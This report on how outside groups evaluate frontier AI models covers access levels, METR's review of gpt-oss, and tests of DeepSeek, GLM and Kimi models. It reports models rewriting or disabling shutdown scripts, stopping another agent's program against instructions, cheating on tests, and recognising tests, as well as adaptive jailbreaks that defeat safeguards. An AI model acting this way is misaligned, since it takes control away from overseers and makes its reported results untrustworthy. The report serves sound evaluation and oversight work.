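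Most outsiders have only black-box access to a model, which means they can send it requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators see everything, including the activity inside the network, and retrain the model. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that black-box access can't support a serious audit. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, which extends the argument.

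The public interface has two obvious defects for evaluators. The developer's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave an evaluator with too few trials to conclude anything. A developer can fix both without revealing the model's internals, by lifting the limits and supplying a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio has received such versions. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

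Evaluators who can only see a model's answers have to rely on samples. Suppose that Alder-1 gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.90. An attacker who asks 5,000 times will almost certainly get it. An evaluator with grey-box access can write out the answer, look up the probability that Alder-1 assigns to each successive word and multiply these together. This gives the chance of that exact wording without any sampling. It doesn't give the chance of other wordings, but it can reveal that a model which always refused in tests was close to answering.

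White-box access also lets evaluators retrain the model. Retraining gave OpenAI most of what it learned about gpt-oss and biology. Evaluators can also use the network's internal activity to search for weaknesses more efficiently than by trying one prompt after another.

Evaluators also need information about the model. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer ran its own tests can't tell why two scores differ, and may spend half the available time on something the developer has already checked. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine access to the model with information about it. Their access levels, such as AL3, describe what an evaluator receives, and are easily confused with Brundage's assurance levels, such as AAL-3, which describe how sure an auditor can be.

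| Access level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The proposal is sensible, but someone has to decide whether an update is minor before the evaluators have examined it, and that will normally be the developer. OpenAI used a similar label to justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model."

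Companies have real reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. A model's word probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and design, and an evaluator with an unrestricted version could use it for a cyberattack. Someone who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry one firm's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage such risks with nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators can also analyze a model's internals through a controlled interface without holding the weights. These arrangements take staff time, and some of the technical tools are still awkward. Secure enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at once.

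The objection about secrets mostly doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because everyone already has white-box access to it. The developer can still give evaluators information, and time to test the model before release.

A team that has a model's weights for four days may learn less than one that has good black-box access for a month, because building tools for an unfamiliar network takes time. A report that describes "deep access" should therefore also say how many days the access lasted.

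### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

Outsiders can check a developer's work without testing the model, as METR did for OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Before the release, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods to judge whether the planned retraining would reveal if an attacker could push the model past the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

OpenAI sent METR and other reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results came from trying the method on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. Ordinary customers do not receive this kind of information, and the reviewers received it while OpenAI could still change the experiment.

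The review had tight limits. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A serious weakness that needed two months to fix would therefore have been out of scope. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also didn't consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or what might happen if a biology start-up retrained the model heavily and published the result.

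METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR classed one more recommendation as partly addressed, which may explain the difference between eight and nine. Which recommendations OpenAI adopted matters more than the exact total. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only a third of the proposed additional tests.

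Some of the changes clearly improved the study. METR had looked especially closely at ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that also passed this test would have been much harder to describe as below "High". An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also gave the retrained model practice on protocols to which o3 had deliberately added errors.

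The sixth urgent recommendation was to state clearly what would make a model "High". OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, weighing test results, threats and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after publication, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

Both answers may be true, if the thresholds are one consideration among several. But a registered threshold reassures outsiders only if someone outside the company has seen it. METR suggested a practical compromise, which would take almost no extra work. The company would update its thresholds regularly and show each version to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

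METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. It had originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft when describing how OpenAI responded on the thresholds, the point on which METR was least satisfied. OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because drafts are confidential.

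Readers know about this only because METR told them. An approval clause seriously weakens any outside review, but a reviewer can partly make up for it by disclosing every material edit. Without that disclosure, readers should assume that a company with the right to approve the text may have used that right.

### Government testing before release

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the developer, and it can bring knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that a private evaluator may lack. The UK AI Security Institute tested the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI included the findings in its September 2026 system card. A company would be unlikely to choose to advertise the institute's finding about simulated attacks on software suppliers.

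The public often learns of a government institute's findings through the company's system card, so readers may see only what the developer selected or summarized. The institute also needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and it might find the next model harder to get if it published something embarrassing without the company's agreement. A card that includes government findings should therefore reproduce the institute's own wording and state how many days the institute had to test the model.

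After a model is released, a government can choose its own tests and publish the results when it likes. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from spring 2026. DeepSeek's technical report described V4 as competitive with leading American models. CAISI ran tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and the model did worse on some of them, including a programming test whose questions the testers had kept private and difficult hacking exercises.

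The American government has an interest in finding a Chinese model inferior, so CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks beforehand and could not pick the ones that gave the result it wanted. A private evaluator could do the same, and this precaution is worth looking for in any outside test. But CAISI's results came after the weights were public, too late to alter the release, though they could still inform buyers.

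### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly ran an internal evaluation of frontier risks but did not publish the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). A year later it paid the consultancy Concordia AI to publish some evaluation results. Concordia released its report on 25 November 2026 and summarises it in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). "0813" refers to 13 August, the day DeepSeek released this version of the model.

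DeepSeek commissioned the work, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions, so the only public account of the terms is Concordia AI's. Publishing the relevant clauses of the contract would let readers check that account.

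The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measure abilities, 13 measure how the model tends to behave and seven measure its resistance to attack. The evaluations cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with DeepSeek's April version, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

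The results on ability are fairly reassuring. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best hosted models and the best open-weight models in all five areas. It can help people find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. As Le Monde Informatique notes, this doesn't establish that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than that version did, though still clearly less often than the rival models.

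The findings on safeguards are worse. Concordia AI used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts the approach after each refusal, and the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The summary doesn't show which drop goes with which gain, so readers need the scores in the full report to work out how well the guarded model held up in each area.

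Outside testing supports this finding. According to Stan, FAR.AI had already reported from a stress test that V4 Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle in high-risk areas.

#### The shutdown test

The figures that reached the headlines came from the tests for loss of control, in which the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The evaluators gave the model a task in a simulated workplace that contained a script for switching the model off when it finished. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and went on working.

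Concordia AI's public summary doesn't give the number of cases behind either percentage, and that number greatly affects what a reader can conclude. The table shows what the two percentages would establish, at 95% confidence, for three possible numbers of independent cases.

| Cases in each condition | True rate without guardrails | True rate with guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23–59% | 4–30% |
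| 100 | 31–50% | 7–20% |
| 400 | 35–45% | 9–16% |

With 25 cases, the counts would be ten and three, and the difference could just about be due to chance. With 100, they would be 40 and 12, and the guardrails would almost certainly be the cause. The meaning of "relevant" also matters. If the evaluators excluded runs in which the model finished before it came across the script, the 40% describes only the runs in which it had a chance to resist. A reader would need to check both details in the full report before relying on the figure.

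Evaluation awareness complicates it further. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised well-known tests, including this one, and advises caution in interpreting the results. Faisal reports signs of awareness in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. If the 40% resistance rate describes the same set of runs, at least half of the resisting runs must also have shown signs of awareness.

It is hard to know whether this raised or lowered the rate of resistance. The model may have behaved better than it would in real use, or it may have treated the scenario as a story about a rebellious machine and played the part. The most useful figure would be the rate of resistance in the 20% of runs without signs of awareness, but the published percentages are compatible with any rate from zero to 100% in those runs. Faisal reports that Concordia AI treats the behaviour as an early warning and cautions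 against reading intent into it, which seems about right.

The wording of the instructions can also change the result. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group, ran a similar test on a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. That model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The closeness of 39% and 40% is probably a coincidence, since the models and tests differed. The 2% suggests that much of the behaviour comes from a strong push to finish the task, and that a clear instruction, which a business can already add to its own system, can override that push.

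#### What black-box testing left out

V4 Pro 0813 is an open-weight model, so Concordia AI could have downloaded it, removed its refusals and tested what it could do without them. Concordia AI's summary instead describes black-box testing through an interface and presents this as a sign of independence. Independence from DeepSeek is a real merit, but downloading the public weights would have been just as independent and would have allowed a harder test.

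Concordia AI checked its logs for cases where the model had refused a test of ability or found a shortcut instead of solving the problem. It saw a tendency to search directly for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment, but few exact shortcuts. It also checked whether the test questions might have been in the model's training data. But a logged refusal doesn't show how the model would have answered after hostile retraining, so an attacker's altered copy might rank differently against the best open-weight models.

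DeepSeek published its policy eight days later. Based on Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro 0813 would apparently fall into the policy's lowest tier, L1, in every area. But Concordia AI concludes that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use, because weak safeguards can cancel the advantage. DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessment for L1 should catch a drop of 40 to 65 points under attack.

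The other weakness was that Concordia AI published 15 weeks after the release. Tencent, another Chinese developer, did better on timing in November by working with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release.

The three arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR and gpt-oss | UK AI Security Institute and GPT-6 Astra | Concordia AI and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|---|
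| Subject | OpenAI's test methods | The model's alignment | The model, in five risk areas |
| Timing | Before release | In time for the system card | 15 weeks after release |
| Funding | METR's account mentions no fee | Public money | A fee from DeepSeek, agreed in advance |
| Publication | METR published, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI's card included the findings | Concordia AI published, with no review by DeepSeek |
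| Known response | OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations | OpenAI disclosed the findings | None so far |

Each of the three arrangements has a strength that another lacks. METR could change the experiment before an irreversible decision, but OpenAI had to approve METR's text. Concordia AI could publish whatever it found, but too late to affect the release. None of the three covered the whole company, so even on a generous reading they would rate about AAL-1.

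### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for more than a century, with mixed results. The best-known failure is Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and collapsed in 2001. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. An auditor in that position risks losing both fees if it upsets the client.

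Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law bars audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and puts a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Companies still pay for their own audits. The reform rests on the idea that this is acceptable if the auditor has no larger business with the company to protect, the managers under examination don't choose the auditor, and somebody checks the auditor's work.

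*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors became more truthful and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, and smoke is easier to measure than a model's willingness to deceive. Still, it is good evidence that auditors can become less honest when the company they audit chooses and pays them, and that better terms can restore much of that honesty.

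Reformers of AI evaluation have four main replies to the problem of payment.

Concordia AI's fee did not depend on what it found, so it could not earn more from the contract by reporting favorable results. But a fixed fee doesn't remove an evaluator's interest in winning future work. Concordia AI also sells advice on safety and governance, and it wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the comparison models. There is no sign that either fact affected the results, but the Enron case suggests that an evaluator's other business deserves the most attention. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose all such relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the companies they audit, in either direction.

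Publication rights matter more than a fixed fee, because an evaluator that may publish anything stakes its reputation in public. Concordia AI had stronger rights than METR, perhaps slightly too strong, since DeepSeek had no chance to point out a factual mistake, such as a wrong setting in the interface. A sensible contract would let the developer see the facts before publication, give it a fixed number of days to comment and allow the evaluator to print the comments beside the findings. It would also cover what happens if the developer dislikes the first results and ends the contract, because a right to publish a finished report is useless if the developer can stop the work halfway.

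Outside evaluators also need oversight. Without common standards, a developer can ask several evaluators for their proposed methods and hire the one with the least demanding methods, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement. Published standards for outside evaluations now exist, but SecureBio's review of its conduct against one was a self-assessment. The European AI Office included Concordia AI among 20 organisations in a workshop on what qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. That invitation is a sign of expertise but should not be treated as accreditation. AI has no equivalent of the American board that can inspect an audit firm's files and fine the firm.

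**Public funding.** Government institutes don't take fees from the developer, and a central pool could let private evaluators do without them too. Companies would pay into the pool according to their size, and someone other than the developer would assign the evaluator, as in Gujarat. This looks like the best of the four remedies for a check before release. But the pool would need to be run by a body that both companies and the public trust, and evaluators would need guaranteed access, since outside funding doesn't oblige the developer to let them in.

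Fangcun AI took no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek for its test, so DeepSeek had no obvious hold over it. But the group had only the public interface, which limited what it could test. An evaluator that is independent of one developer may also still have ties to others. Fangcun AI worked with Tencent, a competitor of DeepSeek, only weeks later.

Any pressure a fee creates will push towards good news, so until better arrangements exist, readers can usually believe a paid evaluator's unfavourable findings but have more reason to check its favourable ones. Concordia AI's finding that jailbreaks cut the model's safety scores by 40 to 65 points needs little further support, particularly as FAR.AI had found the same weakness. Concordia AI's finding that the model's dangerous abilities are below the frontier deserves a closer look at how it elicited them, and would be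 the more useful of the two for someone else to repeat.

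## How researchers test a model whose developer has published nothing

Outsiders don't need a developer's cooperation to test its model. The best-studied case is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai advertised the model's programming ability but reported no results on cyberattack ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). At least six outside groups then tested it. One found that it refused most malicious hacking requests, while another found that it refused nothing. Both were probably right, because they had made different requests.

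### The question and the version

An evaluator should first write down a question narrow enough to test, such as whether GLM-5.2 can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack as well as the best American models can. "Is GLM-5.2 safe?" is too broad. The question has to come first because it determines whether the evaluator should treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around or as the result. Writing it down also makes it harder to run twenty tests and report only the three with alarming results.

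The evaluator then has to establish which version it is testing. In October 2026 Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which is easy to confuse with V4 Pro 0813, the August model that Concordia AI assessed at DeepSeek's request. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, but Fangcun AI ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, according to AsiaOne. Liu (2026) reported in *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* that a beta test of V4.1 Flash had begun by 9 September, so Fangcun AI may have started on a beta version. In that case its figures could mix results from two slightly different models. If a model is updated during testing, the evaluator should report the results for each version separately.

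Downloaded weights don't change, but people often run them in compressed form. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in eight bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests of science and mathematics to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had made the model perform worse. Any outside group can run this check at little expense, and if it doesn't, the developer can dismiss a poor result as the tester's mistake.

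### Interface, other host or downloaded weights

Outsiders can reach an open-weight model in three ways.

| Route | What the results describe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's interface | The model plus any filters the developer runs | The developer can change the model or close the account during the test |
| Another company's servers | The model under that company's settings and filters | The host may have compressed or altered the model |
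| Downloaded weights | The bare model, in a copy that stays the same | The hardware is expensive, and the results may not apply to the developer's own service |

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It warns that tests through Z.ai's interface or another host could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI's refusal figures are therefore most useful for judging what someone with a private copy can do. A customer of Z.ai's hosted service would need a separate test.

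Running the weights takes a lot of hardware. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters. At eight bits each, they take up 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so an evaluator needs at least six of them just to load the model. A small group will usually have to rent the machines or use a copy of the model hosted by another company.

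A host may also block some requests before they reach the model. Moonshot AI's service blocked three prompts intended for Kimi K2.6 during the *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the firm Superagent wrote for Ubicloud, a cloud provider. The researchers excluded those prompts from the score. That was correct for a study of the model itself, but a business choosing a hosted service would want to count the blocks in the service's favour.

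### Tests and reference models

Public tests let readers compare a result with earlier ones, but they are more likely than private tests to have been in the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 on a well-known public programming test and on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages.

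| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 11.8 points |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 19.0 points |

GLM-5.2 also scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which contradicts Z.ai's claim. The wider gap could mean that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, but it doesn't prove this, because PortBench is also a harder test.

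Another limitation of fixed tests, public or private, is that they don't adapt after a failed attempt, as a real attacker would. Superagent's researchers therefore ran a set of standard tests, then used an AI agent to attack each model, learn from its failures and try again. Both columns of scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | Standard tests | Adaptive attacks | Attack ideas that worked |
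|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 | 90 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94 | 58 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 94 | 50 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 | 35 | 40 of 63 |

A buyer who looked only at the standard tests would have thought three of these models equally safe. The adaptive scores are rough because the agent chose different attacks for each model. The small gap between Kimi and Nemotron could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and the others is far too large for chance to explain.

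Researchers usually interpret a model's score by finding an older leading model with about the same score and counting the months between the two releases. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. It combined many tests into one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On this scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points stronger has a 76% chance and one 400 points stronger has a 91% chance.

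Saying that a model is "four months behind" can understate the difference in ability, so a report should also give the scores. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released only two months earlier, scored 57%. The leading models had improved so quickly that spring that a short delay corresponded to a large difference in ability.

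Hosted models used for comparison can be hard to test. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, tried to compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI avoided this problem because it could test American models with their system-level safeguards off. Without such access, an outsider may be able to test the undocumented open model more fully than the hosted model used for comparison.

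### Elicitation

An evaluator has no guide to getting the best performance from a model whose developer has published no safety report, but the developer's public recommendations are a sensible start. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings throughout and Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

The number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts any success, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Two groups could therefore publish very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Limits on how much text a model may produce affect scores too, particularly on long attacks.

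The UK AI Security Institute describes the limits of its testing in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It allowed five attempts at each short task and up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each attack on a simulated network. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers then tried again. They did not tune their methods to each open-weight model, and they think their results slightly understate what the models can do.

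CAISI didn't test copies with the trained refusals removed. For GLM-5.2, this probably made little difference to the tests of hacking ability, since the model was willing to write attacks anyway. The omission matters more in biology, where the model refused some questions and an attacker could remove those refusals.

### Grading and checking by hand

Most groups use another model to grade thousands of answers, and the grader needs the right instructions because a model can agree to a dangerous request and then write something useless. CAISI therefore measured both whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much relevant detail it gave. The jailbreaks CAISI tried often made the answers less detailed, so the compliance rate alone would have been misleading. However, CAISI's biology test did not measure accuracy, and a detailed answer may still be wrong.

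People should also read a random sample of the full records. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 and found that it had cheated to get some correct answers, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A program that checked only the final answers could have credited the model with skills it hadn't shown. If cheating occurs in 5% of runs, a person who reads 60 randomly chosen records has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

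The sample should include the model's reasoning where the interface displays it. Superagent's researchers found cases in which a model refused in its answer after producing the forbidden material in its visible reasoning. Graders who read only the answer counted these as safe refusals. The researchers accepted an adaptive attack as successful only if it worked again on a second run and a review intended to show it was a false alarm failed to do so. More groups should do this, because an evaluator who tries long enough can easily find one strange output.

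### Why six tests of GLM-5.2 differ

The first outside results came from two security firms, Semgrep and Graphistry, whose evaluations appear in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

| Tester | What it tested | Finding on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep and Graphistry | Finding software flaws and investigating attacks | Level with leading American models |
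| CAISI | Nine tests of ability, plus hijacking and safeguards | Cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6; mixed safeguards |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks | Similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks |
| Irregular | Short tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended research | Strong on short tasks; solved none of the others |
| SaferAI | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | A few months behind leading American models; refused nothing |

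The disagreement about refusals mostly comes from how the testers worded their requests. CAISI wrote 30 questions with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, without saying the purpose was malicious, and the model refused none. That result is compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 26% on such tasks, but SaferAI's separate cyber test agrees with it and makes a rate that high less likely.

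Much of the disagreement about ability comes from differences in task length. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. Irregular also found that the model often completed the early stages of an attack but couldn't finish it. Short tasks alone would not have revealed this weakness, and Semgrep and Graphistry's more favourable results concern narrower jobs than a complete attack.

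The British institute, AISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind the leading models on short cyber tasks, while its American counterpart, CAISI, estimated the general American lead over Chinese models at roughly eight months. Both can be correct, because CAISI's figure also covers subjects such as mathematics and science. On the simulated network, AISI found V4 Pro weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading model in cybersecurity even then.

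### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI therefore had outside evidence four days before the planned release of the weights, when it could still change its plans.

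| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model achieved full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparison. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi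 K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

The way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run in their quick assessment, so their overall estimate of its cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that test, higher than the 21.4% (±0.9 points) in CAISI's own report earlier that month. The institutes don't explain the difference, which could come from different settings or a different limit on effort. Kimi K3's 32% is better compared with the 24%, because both figures come from the same assessment.

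### What Fangcun AI found through the public interface

Fangcun AI tested how an agent running on V4.1 Flash behaves, rather than how well it can attack a network. It ran 34 evaluations to see whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. According to AsiaOne, the model did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But in one long task it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being instructed not to interfere.

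This is useful evidence for a business that plans to let the model work unsupervised, although Fangcun AI warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Testing the bare model would require repeating the evaluations on downloaded weights, if DeepSeek publishes them for that version.

### Notifying the developer and publishing

The developer should see the findings before publication and have a fixed time to comment, as in a commissioned evaluation. If the model is hosted, the developer can also repair a dangerous flaw before others learn of it. Publication shouldn't be blocked if the developer doesn't respond. DeepSeek didn't immediately answer questions about Fangcun AI's findings, and Z.ai didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2.

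Software security researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw until the maker has fixed it. This works poorly for open weights, because old copies never receive the fix. In *Security Stress Test*, its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, FAR.AI observed that one piece of attack text could work unchanged on many different requests, so people with little skill could reuse it indefinitely. Publishing such text would do lasting harm, but testers can publish the success rate, the kind of harm and a general description of the weakness. They can send the text itself only to the developer and perhaps to companies that host the model and can filter for it.

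The tester's report should meet the same standard as a developer's safety report. It should also explain how the tester accessed the model and list the test dates, the funding source and any reply from the developer.

### How long the public waits

Outside results often come faster than one might expect. The table gives the earliest outside result in press accounts and the institutes' publications.

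| Model | Release | Outside result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Semgrep and Graphistry, by 25 June | At most 9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, hosted only | UK and US institutes, 23 July | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Announced 14 August 2026 | CAISI, 17 September | At most 34 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Fangcun AI, 27 October | 10 days |

The DeepSeek delay should be counted from the release of the model that Fangcun AI tested. V4 Pro 0813 came out on 13 August, 75 days before news of Fangcun AI's results, but it wasn't the model tested.

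A fast result may also be a narrow one. The first public results on GLM-5.2 concerned its usefulness for security work. CAISI (2026) finished a fuller government assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after that, so the public had no results from CAISI for more than half of GLM-5.2's time as Z.ai's newest model.

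Testers therefore need to repeat the work on each important version. Irregular had seen GLM-5.2 fail every multi-stage attack but recorded some successes with GLM-5.3, so anyone who relied on the earlier results would have underestimated the new model within two months. Z.ai had planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks on safety grounds, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the delay didn't produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests by Anthropic.

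### A small team or a standing monitor

In March 2026, the researchers who had accidentally run GPT-5.2 Pro on a biology test proposed a standing team of one to three people at an existing organisation to quickly assess important models released without safety results. They offered to share a list of suitable tests with anyone interested. The tests they named publicly included LAB-Bench for biology research, the Virology Capabilities Test, and EVM-Bench for flaws in programs that run on blockchains. They also thought a developer should at least run something like Petri, a tool for detecting misbehaviour in simulated conversations. A more ambitious team would write new tests, study the insides of models for signs of deliberate underperformance, and explain its findings to officials.

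They saw cost as the main obstacle. Their accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro had cost $6,000, but many open-weight models are much cheaper to test. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. Ten attempts with V4 Pro would cost about $12 in computing. The salaries of people who can build the tests and read the records are a much larger expense.

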